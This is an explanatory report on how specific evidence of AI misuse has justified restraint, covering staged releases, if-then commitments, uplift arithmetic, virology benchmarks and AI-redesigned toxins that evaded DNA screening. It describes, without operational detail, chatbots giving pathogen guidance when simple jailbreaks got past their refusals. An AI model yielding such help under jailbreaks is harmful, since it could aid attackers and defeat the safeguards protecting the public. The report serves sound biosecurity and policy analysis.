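# How evidence of specific AI misuse has been used to justify restraint

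## What it means to tie restraint to demonstrated misuse

AI developers and governments sometimes delay a model's release, limit who may use it, add safeguards, or forbid its release altogether. These precautions are forms of restraint, and the people they burden will want a reason for them. Some reasons are general, such as the argument that the world should slow down because AI is growing powerful faster than anyone can understand or control it. Others are specific to a model and the harm it helps a certain kind of person do. Developers' published safety policies rely heavily on specific reasons, above all the fear that a chatbot could help someone with little scientific training make a biological weapon.

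The best-known general appeals date from the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that drew more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might eventually replace people. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

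Neither text specifies who would use which model to do what harm, so no experiment could show whether the danger had arrived. The pause letter's signatories wanted powerful systems built only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and reasonable people could disagree about that indefinitely. The lack of a clear test matters a good deal to a company deciding whether to release a model next week, though it hardly matters in a call for attention.

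Researchers can test a specific claim about misuse by recruiting the kind of person it describes, giving them the model and seeing how far they get. A specific claim also suggests a remedy, and if the claim turns out to be false, the restraint can be lifted. But a restraint tied to one kind of misuse, such as a filter against weapons advice, does nothing about harms that nobody thought to name. This approach also doesn't address the fear of losing control of AI, which runs through the pause letter, because that could happen without anyone misusing the technology.

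### Misuse, uplift and marginal risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as distinct from harm that the system causes on its own. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other tools they have. Studies of biological uplift usually concern novices, people with little or basic scientific training, though definitions vary. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend, and it counts an effort as a misuse attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

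Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, including other models, already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, made the idea central to the debate over open models, which anyone can download. They ask an analyst to name the threat and the attacker, describe the risk and the defences that exist without the model, show what the model adds, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions. Six of the seven misuse studies they examined did not complete all of these steps, which did not make the studies wrong but meant that none of the six could show added risk by itself. Kapoor and colleagues found real incidents and clear harm from sexual images made without the subject's consent. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the discovery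 of software flaws with open models, though cyber capability has changed greatly since then.

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline used to measure it. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021 (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026), so a dangerous model still counts as dangerous however many rivals match it. If the baseline were the latest competing model instead, its marginal risk might be close to zero, even while the total risk from all models rose.

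### The if-then commitment

Most specific reasons for restraint now take the form of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model shows a named dangerous capability, named safeguards will be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A complete commitment specifies the capability that triggers it, a way to test for that capability, the safeguards, and what the developer will do if the safeguards are not ready. The level of ability at which the commitment takes effect is called the capability threshold, or "tripwire" in Karnofsky's primer.

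Karnofsky's main example of a trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious novice interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon of mass destruction. He roughly describes the novice as someone with a college education, no deep relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. He puts a substantial chance at roughly anything above 10 percent.

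An ideal test would give such people basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use progressively less realistic substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert give advice by chat, learn where it helps most, and turn the transcripts into quicker tests. The cheapest method, which most testers were using in 2024, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

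A low score on an easy-to-run test is reassuring, because a model that cannot answer the questions an adviser would face is unlikely to be much of an adviser. But a high score shows little, because answering questions falls far short of guiding an amateur through months of laboratory work. In December of the same year, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed "limit evals" for this situation, the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still pose no danger outside the laboratory, but there would be no practical way left to find out, and the developer should arguably assume that it was dangerous.

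The safeguards in the example must block two ways of getting the advice. Determined users must be reliably unable to get it from the released model, even with jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to act against its safeguards. Terrorists must also be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who has the weights can remove its training to refuse. A developer that cannot ensure both should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, that means pausing development earlier, when tests suggest that the threshold is near.

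This approach appeals for political reasons as much as technical ones. People who expect the capability within a year and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same promise, since the sceptics think it will require little of them beyond the testing. Karnofsky acknowledged that voluntary promises alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that early ones might include an escape clause in case a rival without such commitments was close to building something more capable.

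Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI's High capability threshold come from such policies. The safeguards have proved workable, but the testing and the promise to delay have worked less well. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that thresholds set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

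At the same time, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready, arguing that a company stopping alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with regular risk reports and a roadmap of non-binding goals, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, keeps both.

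### The arithmetic of uplift

Even a clean test result measures only part of the danger. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that capability thresholds track a source of risk and not the risk itself, which also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and what happens next. They and Anterola and colleagues both estimate harm as a product of three factors. In its simplest form, the harm that a model adds in a year is

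added expected harm = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p*₁ the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model, *p*₀ the chance without it, and *h* the harm done by each success.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines uplift as a ratio. Readers can't judge how much to worry from that ratio unless they also know the chance of success without the model. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 groups a year attempt an attack, that each has a 1 percent chance of success without the model and 3 percent with it, and that a success kills 1,000 people. The added expected harm is 10 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 200 deaths a year. If the chances were instead 0.001 percent and 0.003 percent, the model would still triple the chance of success, but the added expected harm would be only 0.2 deaths a year.

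The simple formula also treats *N* and *h* as fixed, though a model may change them. Better odds of success can lead more people to try. If attempts in the invented case double to 20, expected deaths rise from 100 without the model to 600 with it, an increase of 500 rather than the 200 given by the simple formula. Anterola and colleagues therefore give a general version that lets all three factors change. Clymer and colleagues keep the number of attempts fixed and focus on time. Experts estimate how long novices would persist and how their chance of success grows as they do, and safeguards help by making novices spend some of that time on jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative.

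Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each one. Help with planning multiplies the overall chance, but that chance stays small if delivery remains close to impossible. Anterola and colleagues also caution that treating each stage as a single hurdle understates the risk when an attacker can choose among several ways to acquire or deliver an agent.

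Each kind of evidence covers only part of this formula. A test of a model's knowledge helps estimate *p*₁, mostly for the planning stage. Only a trial with a control group measures the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀, but it uses a harmless substitute task and leaves *N* and *h* to judgement. Misuse that a company catches on its own service gives a minimum for *N*, but seldom shows what the same people would have managed without the model. Cases with injured victims provide evidence of *h* and prove that *p*₁ is above zero, but they also leave *p*₀ unknown.

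Results for one kind of attacker do not carry over easily to another. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level of capability, but a modest improvement for them could matter more in absolute terms.

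### Why biology became the leading case

Karnofsky's criteria for a good tripwire largely explain the choice. The threat should carry a real chance of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion, and it should remain that damaging after society has had time to respond. Large-scale fraud fits the last criterion poorly, because early losses would prompt banks to improve their defences. Society would have much less opportunity to learn from early incidents in a pandemic. The Carnegie Endowment primer cites estimates for COVID-19 of 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output.

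Few people have the skill to make such a weapon. Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus with a published genome. Fewer still would want to, and very few people have both the skill and the desire. If attacks are rare because expertise is scarce, a model that gives every would-be attacker an expert adviser removes the main protection.

The argument depends mostly on that "if". Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be a major barrier, and that stronger interventions may be possible at later stages. Karnofsky accepts that tight control over materials, such as made-to-order DNA, might stop even a well-advised attacker. Anterola and colleagues think the physical and hands-on barriers are still effective, but that laboratory automation and biological design software are weakening them.

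Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times for analysts to estimate a success rate from history. In cybersecurity, analysts can use breach reports and simulated attacks to correct a bad estimate of any of the three factors, but Anterola and colleagues conclude that none of the three is observable in biology. Developers have thus applied their most prominent restraint in the field where the harm would be gravest and direct evidence is hardest to get. Whether restraint should wait for such evidence is separately disputed.

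### The kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstration | A system can produce something dangerous in at least one case | Whether anyone would try it, and whether they need the system |
| Knowledge test | A model has, or lacks, knowledge that an attacker would need | Whether knowledge leads to success in practice |
| Controlled trial | How much better people do with the model on a safe substitute task | The number of attackers, the harm, and the effect of newer models |
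| Cyber capability finding | A model can find or exploit software flaws, or complete a simulated attack | Who would use it, and how far defenders gain from the same ability |
| Misuse caught in a deployed system | Real people attempt the harm, and by what methods | Attempts that nobody detected, and what the users could have done anyway |
| Harm to victims | Misuse succeeds, and what it costs | How much of the harm the model added |

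## Demonstrations that a system could be misused

Researchers can show that a misuse is possible by carrying it out themselves, under conditions where nobody gets hurt. Such a demonstration takes few resources, and a legislator can understand it quickly. But most early demonstrations did not establish whether people would do more harm with the AI system than without it.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

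In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented hand-picked samples alongside a list of possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and spam. OpenAI released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code.

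At that stage, the samples were the only demonstration that the system could be misused. Getting a good one took a few tries, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half the attempts were reasonable. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It then adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, with time in between to study each one.

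Outside partners used those nine months to test the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it further on extremist writing from four ideologies, and it produced propaganda for each. A Cornell University team surveyed readers, who gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version about half the size. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cited that small gap as a reason to publish. In an earlier Cornell test, readers found the best articles from both versions about as credible as real New York Times stories. None of these tests measured uplift, meaning whether a propagandist would do better with GPT-2 than with paid writers.

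In OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported "minimal evidence of misuse" after monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They saw people discussing misuse, and a small number of explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code and nothing on a large scale. The people discussing misuse showed limited technical understanding, and press coverage of the original announcement seemed to have prompted much of the talk. The researchers concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought, but they could not rule out misuse by governments, whose activity is much harder to observe.

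OpenAI may have exaggerated the danger, or delaying the full model's release may have prevented misuse by keeping it from outsiders. Exaggeration looks somewhat more likely, because the half-size version was nearly as convincing and had been public since August, and students at Brown University had published a similar model. Still, a few months is little time to build a disinformation operation.

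Critics had complained about the evidence from the start. The digital-rights group EFF warned in February 2019 about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had staged the release of its own text generator, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise by saying that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating its own because there might not be any. By that reasoning, the release was useful whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. It also gave later developers a precedent for decisions such as Anthropic's in 2026 to restrict its Mythos model over cyber capability.

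### Toxic molecules and a classroom exercise

Later demonstrations involved weapons rather than deceptive text. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described an experiment with a drug company's model for proposing new molecules. The model normally avoided toxic compounds, but the researchers had it search for them. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates that it predicted to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons.

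The researchers made none of these molecules and did not assess whether anyone could. They also did not compare the model with what a trained chemist could find in the published literature, where VX and several of the others already appeared. An attacker with a list of candidates would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the compound and survive the process. The experiment did show that a beneficial tool could be turned to harmful use with little effort, which surprised the people who had built it. The restraint that followed was mostly advice. Urbina and colleagues recommended more control over access to such models and better ethics training for scientists.

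The following year, an MIT class asked whether chatbots could help people with no scientific training cause a pandemic. Three groups of three or four students and instructors, all without graduate-level science training, spent an hour questioning several chatbots, including GPT-4. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chatbots named four candidate pathogens, outlined how someone might obtain them, and suggested where a person without laboratory skills could turn for help. The chatbots gave most of the answers freely, and when one refused, simple jailbreaks often worked.

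The chatbots also made mistakes, such as omitting an essential requirement for one of the pathogens. Soice and colleagues accepted that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They attributed this mainly to the lack of publicly known agents likely to cause one, not to weak chatbots or strong safeguards. They argued that chatbots would make such an agent widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified one.

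### The missing comparison

Every group in the class had chatbots, so without a group that had only the internet, there is no way to tell how much the chatbots added. The students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, which mixed the two sources of help. Much of what the chatbots supplied was a guide to published papers and commercial suppliers. A patient person with a search engine might also have put this together, perhaps in a week, or might never have known what to search for. Three more groups working without chatbots for the same hour would have given at least a hint of the difference.

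Another reason for caution is that the students had already heard experts discuss biological risk, so they knew more than a typical novice. The paper also relies on what each group reported at the end of the hour, without detailed records or repeated prompts. Nobody tried any laboratory work, even with a harmless substitute.

The best reply is that a demonstration is meant to prompt measurement, so it is unfair to judge it as a measurement. Soice and colleagues described their work as a "qualitative classroom exercise" and said they published it because the results were concerning enough to address. Their first request was for outside experts to evaluate new models larger than GPT-3 before the public got access. OpenAI had similarly urged governments, in its GPT-2 announcement, to measure the progress of such systems so that laboratories would have better evidence for their decisions. Researchers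 later ran the kind of controlled trials that the class had lacked.

This reply is convincing when the restraint is testing. Testing is a small burden compared with withholding a model, and it can show that the original worry was mistaken. The reply is much less convincing for more burdensome measures. Soice and colleagues also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous biology papers from their training data. They estimated that this would affect under 1 percent of the publications in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and admitted that models would become less useful in the affected fields. One hour in a classroom is weak evidence for removing those papers, and even weaker evidence for the prediction that models would make pandemic agents widely accessible.

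### From Senate testimony to an executive order

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised the same fear before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) relied on Anthropic's own six-month study with biosecurity experts and did not mention the MIT class. Anthropic and the experts found that AI systems could fill in some of the harder steps in causing biological harm, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the pace of progress, Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without appropriate safeguards, AI systems would fill in all of these steps within two or three years.

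Amodei answered the internet-only objection by saying that some of the steps required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. But outsiders could not check this, because the testimony described the findings only at "a very coarse level of detail" and omitted what the testers had asked, how many testers there were and how often the models had succeeded. Amodei offered senators a private briefing. Secrecy is understandable when the details could help an attacker, but it meant that the public had to trust a claim made by a company with a stake in how Congress regulated its industry.

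The warning still raised concern in both parties, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023). Amodei's forecast also became firmer when repeated. According to The Washington Times (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that witnesses had put the worst biological dangers two years away and that it might be less.

Amodei asked that new models be required to pass safety tests before release, with priority given to national security risks, and he accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. He also said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and he urged Congress to fund it through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

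Three months later, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI with two notable biological provisions. One directed the government to develop a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The order also required developers to report to the government on their most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to include the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results from a model. The second biological provision lowered that threshold a thousandfold, to 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins.

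The case for screening was much older than the demonstrations, although the timing of the order suggests that they led directly to it. Soice and colleagues noted that the importance of screening had been well known since 2006. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. AI gave officials an occasion to strengthen a safeguard that would have made sense without it, and the AI order made screening a condition of federal research funding.

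The lower computing threshold, for models trained on biological sequences, had a weaker connection to the public evidence. Specialists use these models to design proteins and other molecules, whereas the MIT class had used chatbots and Amodei's testimony also concerned language models. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) treats the two kinds of model separately, and its main concern about language models is that they could give more people access to existing capabilities. A lower threshold was reasonable because a model can be good at biological design with far less computing than a general chatbot needs. But none of the 2023 demonstrations showed that danger began at or near 10²³ operations. A rough number was acceptable for triggering a reporting requirement, though it would have been a poor basis for a ban.

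The screening framework followed in April 2024. Scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that met the framework's requirements, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* says those suppliers had to attest that they screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders and kept records.

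President Trump rescinded the AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty and its lower biological threshold. The screening framework outlasted the order by a few months. In May 2025, Trump signed a separate order on biological research that gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The text, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), calls for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening with means of enforcement, so the new administration did not dispute the need for screening. No replacement appeared on time. In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) complained to the office that more than 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. Legis1 (2026) reported that, as of July, the Congressional Research Service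 could not establish whether one existed either.

### Toxins that passed DNA screening

While the US government was finishing the AI order, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found a gap in the kind of DNA screening the order called for. Companies that sell custom DNA use software to compare each request with known dangerous sequences. Horvitz and Wittmann wondered whether AI protein-design tools could rewrite a toxin so that it kept its structure but the software no longer recognized it. They created thousands of digital variants of the poison ricin and tested them with two leading DNA suppliers. The variants went undetected, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

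Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* dates the first internal report to 27 October 2023, three days before Biden signed the order, so it can hardly have been the reason for the screening provision. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the National Security Council's biosecurity lead saw the paper at a workshop that month and cautioned the researchers against distributing it. The researchers kept the finding confidential and brought in the makers of screening software, following procedures that security teams use for newly discovered software flaws.

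The full study, published in *Science* in October 2025, covered about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reported that the screening tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. One tool caught only about 23 percent of the variants, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025). After most suppliers upgraded their software, average detection reached 72 percent.

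*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports a higher figure of 97 percent. This is also an average across the repaired tools, but it counts only the variants that computer measures rated more likely to work as the original protein does. These variants are more relevant because a toxin that no longer functions is useless to an attacker. Saying that the repair raised detection from 23 to 97 percent would still be misleading, because the 23 percent figure describes one tool's performance on all the variants.

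Unlike the MIT class, this study included a comparison. The same software screened the original proteins and the redesigned ones, so the difference in detection showed how much the AI tools increased an attacker's chance of getting past it. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* also found high detection rates for familiar sequences, with every screening tool catching more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences in a standard test.

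The researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins, so the main uncertainty was whether the redesigned toxins would be toxic. A later laboratory study examined this question using harmless proteins, and Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) find its results somewhat reassuring in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. The design tools in the laboratory study may not be good enough to keep a protein working while changing it so much that updated software misses it. There is also little sign that people are trying to make malicious proteins. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the suppliers in the original test, told reporters that "close to zero" people had attempted it. The original study therefore found a flaw in a safeguard but did not show that the flaw had put many people at risk.

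Even so, the Microsoft work is much stronger evidence than the GPT-2 samples. The Microsoft researchers identified a defence, measured how often it failed, and could tell whether the repair worked. Once it did, most of the reason for secrecy was gone, and they published the study while keeping the sensitive data under controlled access. OpenAI feared a harm spread across public debate and had no particular defence to test or repair, so nothing it could have observed in 2019 would have clearly shown that the danger had passed. It released the full model because it had found little misuse, the last increase in size seemed to add little, and others could build the same thing.

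Other people could also repeat the test. In 2026, Wittmann and colleagues broke the redesigned sequences into short pieces to see whether the repaired software would still recognise them. Two of the four tools did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. They warn that the repair will not last if design tools learn to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Screening sequences by function might catch those proteins, but the software for this is not yet ready for use.

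The restraint was also narrow, applying to the release of the findings and to companies that sell DNA, while the AI design tools remained available. Wittmann told Microsoft that people are less likely to overreact and block useful tools when researchers present a fix along with the problem. Anyone who wanted to restrict the design tools themselves would need further evidence, starting with proof that the redesigned toxins work. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, said in Ticong's article that too much attention to software flaws could distract from secret state weapons programmes. Better software does not help with suppliers that still do not screen their orders at all. The 2024 framework was meant to steer federally funded laboratories away from those suppliers.

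## Tests of what models know about biology

Developers have little time to judge a new model before its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, had access to unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. In that time, testers can ask a model hundreds of questions and a few biologists can talk with it at length, but nobody can run a laboratory trial. Judgements about whether a model is nearing a biological threshold therefore rely heavily on sets of questions with known answers, and also on expert red-teaming, in which specialists rate the dangerous help they can get from the model.

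Question sets are most useful for ruling out danger. A low score can justify releasing a model without costly safeguards, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Each question describes a laboratory experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts drew more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, about two-thirds with images. SecureBio also excluded general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology it considered too hazardous.

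In the format SecureBio recommends, the model is given a list of statements and gets credit only if it picks every correct one and no incorrect ones. Even with four statements, a random guess would succeed about once in 16 tries.

SecureBio set a human baseline by giving virologists questions in their stated specialities and letting them use the internet. They averaged 22.1 percent. Models scored well above that in SecureBio's 2025 results, and the lead was larger in SecureBio's later tests of GPT-5.5, its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

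| Model | When | VCT score | Compared with the virologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 version | 33.6% | Better than 75 percent of them |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | Better than 81 percent |
| OpenAI o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | Better than 94 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | Better than all of them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | Better than all of them |
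| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | Far above their average |

Differences of a few points between the leading models mean little. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 59 percent to 56 until Anthropic updated the way it runs the test, which put Mythos 5 ahead by 59 to 55. Models that anyone can download now do about as well. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, the best downloadable model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 percent on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test, while experts scored 21.1.

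The virologists' low scores need some explaining, since virologists do get experiments to work. Each correct answer represents the consensus of a few experts. SecureBio concluded that individual virologists were worse than expected at finding that consensus, while models trained on the writings of the whole field were surprisingly good at it. The comparison is a little unfair to the virologists, who would ask colleagues in practice. But developers worry about someone working alone and in secret, who has no colleagues to ask.

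The test has other limits. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, points out that it covers only single exchanges, whereas a real project would need advice over months. SecureBio also says that the test does not measure how hazardous a model is, since researchers use all the methods in it every day for beneficial work. A novice might not know enough to ask such detailed questions, but SecureBio answers that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can take a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that the test covers the problems where beginners are most likely to need an expert.

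AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the Center for AI Safety, draws a much stronger conclusion. It argues that the results demonstrated an increase in biological risk, and that giving hundreds of millions of people a virologist's skills would raise the chance of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. The test cannot support that claim, because nobody in it used a model to do anything. The commentary is more persuasive in arguing that companies were setting their thresholds too high, since an actual virologist, who could certainly do harm, might score below a model that a company considered safe.

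### WMDP and LAB-Bench

Two older question sets are easier and less informative about risk. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), to measure hazardous knowledge and test methods for making models "unlearn" it. Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. By April 2025, OpenAI's o1 was scoring about 87 percent on WMDP, compared with 60 percent for human experts, according to AI Frontiers.

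LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would be a useful assistant in biological research generally. One part, ProtocolQA, consists of questions about how to correct published laboratory procedures in which a step has been changed or removed. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts 82 such questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 78 percent on them, one percentage point below the human experts.

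In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed these tests for the research group Epoch AI. They consider VCT much more informative because it targets the practical know-how someone would need to make a virus. WMDP's questions often reminded them of a science quiz. They also doubt that ProtocolQA's artificial errors resemble the ones people make in a laboratory, and note that an attacker could look up the correct published procedure.

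### When every model passes

A low score is reassuring only if testers have seen the best the model can do. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions in a related SecureBio test on human pathogens. If a tester marked those refusals as wrong answers, the model would score low, even though a jailbreak might have produced correct ones. Anthropic therefore runs several of its biology tests on a version of the model without the usual training to refuse.

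Anthropic treats a score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as notable once it reaches the virologists' average of 22.1 percent. Scores of 34 and 58 percent are both above that threshold, so they now lead to the same conclusion, that the developer cannot rule out danger. The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, 14 months before the test was public.

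Researchers call a test saturated when models do so well that the results are no longer very informative. In 2025 Anthropic described VCT as saturated because Claude had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time, 43.8 percent, was far from perfect. They were right that researchers could still use the test to compare how much models knew. But for a decision about safeguards, beating the expert average matters more than getting a perfect score, and models had already done that.

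High scores have not always led companies to restraint. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. Reflection's model Beam scored 52 percent on the text-only virology questions, more than double the experts' score, but Reflection rated its effect on biological risk as limited, partly because it was no more capable than comparable downloadable models.

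Harder tests restore some of the lost information, at least for a while. Models' accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on *LABBench2* (2026), a successor to LAB-Bench with open-ended answers and more realistic tasks. SecureBio's World-Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Biologists with PhDs averaged less than 14 percent on it, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 percent. Writing even harder questions may not work for much longer, because test makers need experts who know the right answers. SecureBio had already noticed a few VCT questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer.

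SecureBio has also been moving away from pure knowledge tests and towards asking whether a model "meaningfully" expands harmful capabilities (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*). Some newer tests have the model carry out a task on a computer, such as designing DNA fragments that get past a supplier's screening software. These tasks are closer to what an attacker would do, but harder to mark. Anthropic plans to stop using one of SecureBio's screening tests because the automatic marking can reject designs that might work and accept others that would not produce a functioning virus.

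### What outsiders cannot check

Ho and Berg looked at biological testing by eight AI companies and found no published information about it from four of them: xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Readers could at least criticize the published question sets, because they could see sample questions. For most of the other tests, companies gave so little detail that Ho and Berg could not tell what the results meant. In one Anthropic test of planning for a biological weapon, people using only the internet scored 25 percent, and Anthropic set its level of concern at five times that performance. That would be 125 percent, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100, and Anthropic did not give the range.

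Developers can reply that publishing the details might help an attacker, because a full marking guide for a weapons plan would come close to listing the steps that matter. For this reason, the experts who wrote such a guide for Reflection left out several key items, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

Ho and Berg accept that this is probably part of the explanation, but doubt that it is the whole explanation. Companies also leave out facts that would hardly help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and whether the red-teamers were experts. Without these facts, the public has to trust companies that have a reason to test too little, since an alarming result could force them to add safeguards. Ho and Berg suggest giving more weight to outside groups' tests, though in 2025 these groups often could not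 examine the newest models before release.

Written tests also leave out the physical side of the work, and publishing more would not fix this weakness. Some laboratory skills, such as a feel for handling cells, come only from practice, so a person with perfect instructions can still lack them. Making a virus also takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. The tests that Ho and Berg reviewed barely touched on access to facilities, and none measured hands-on skill.

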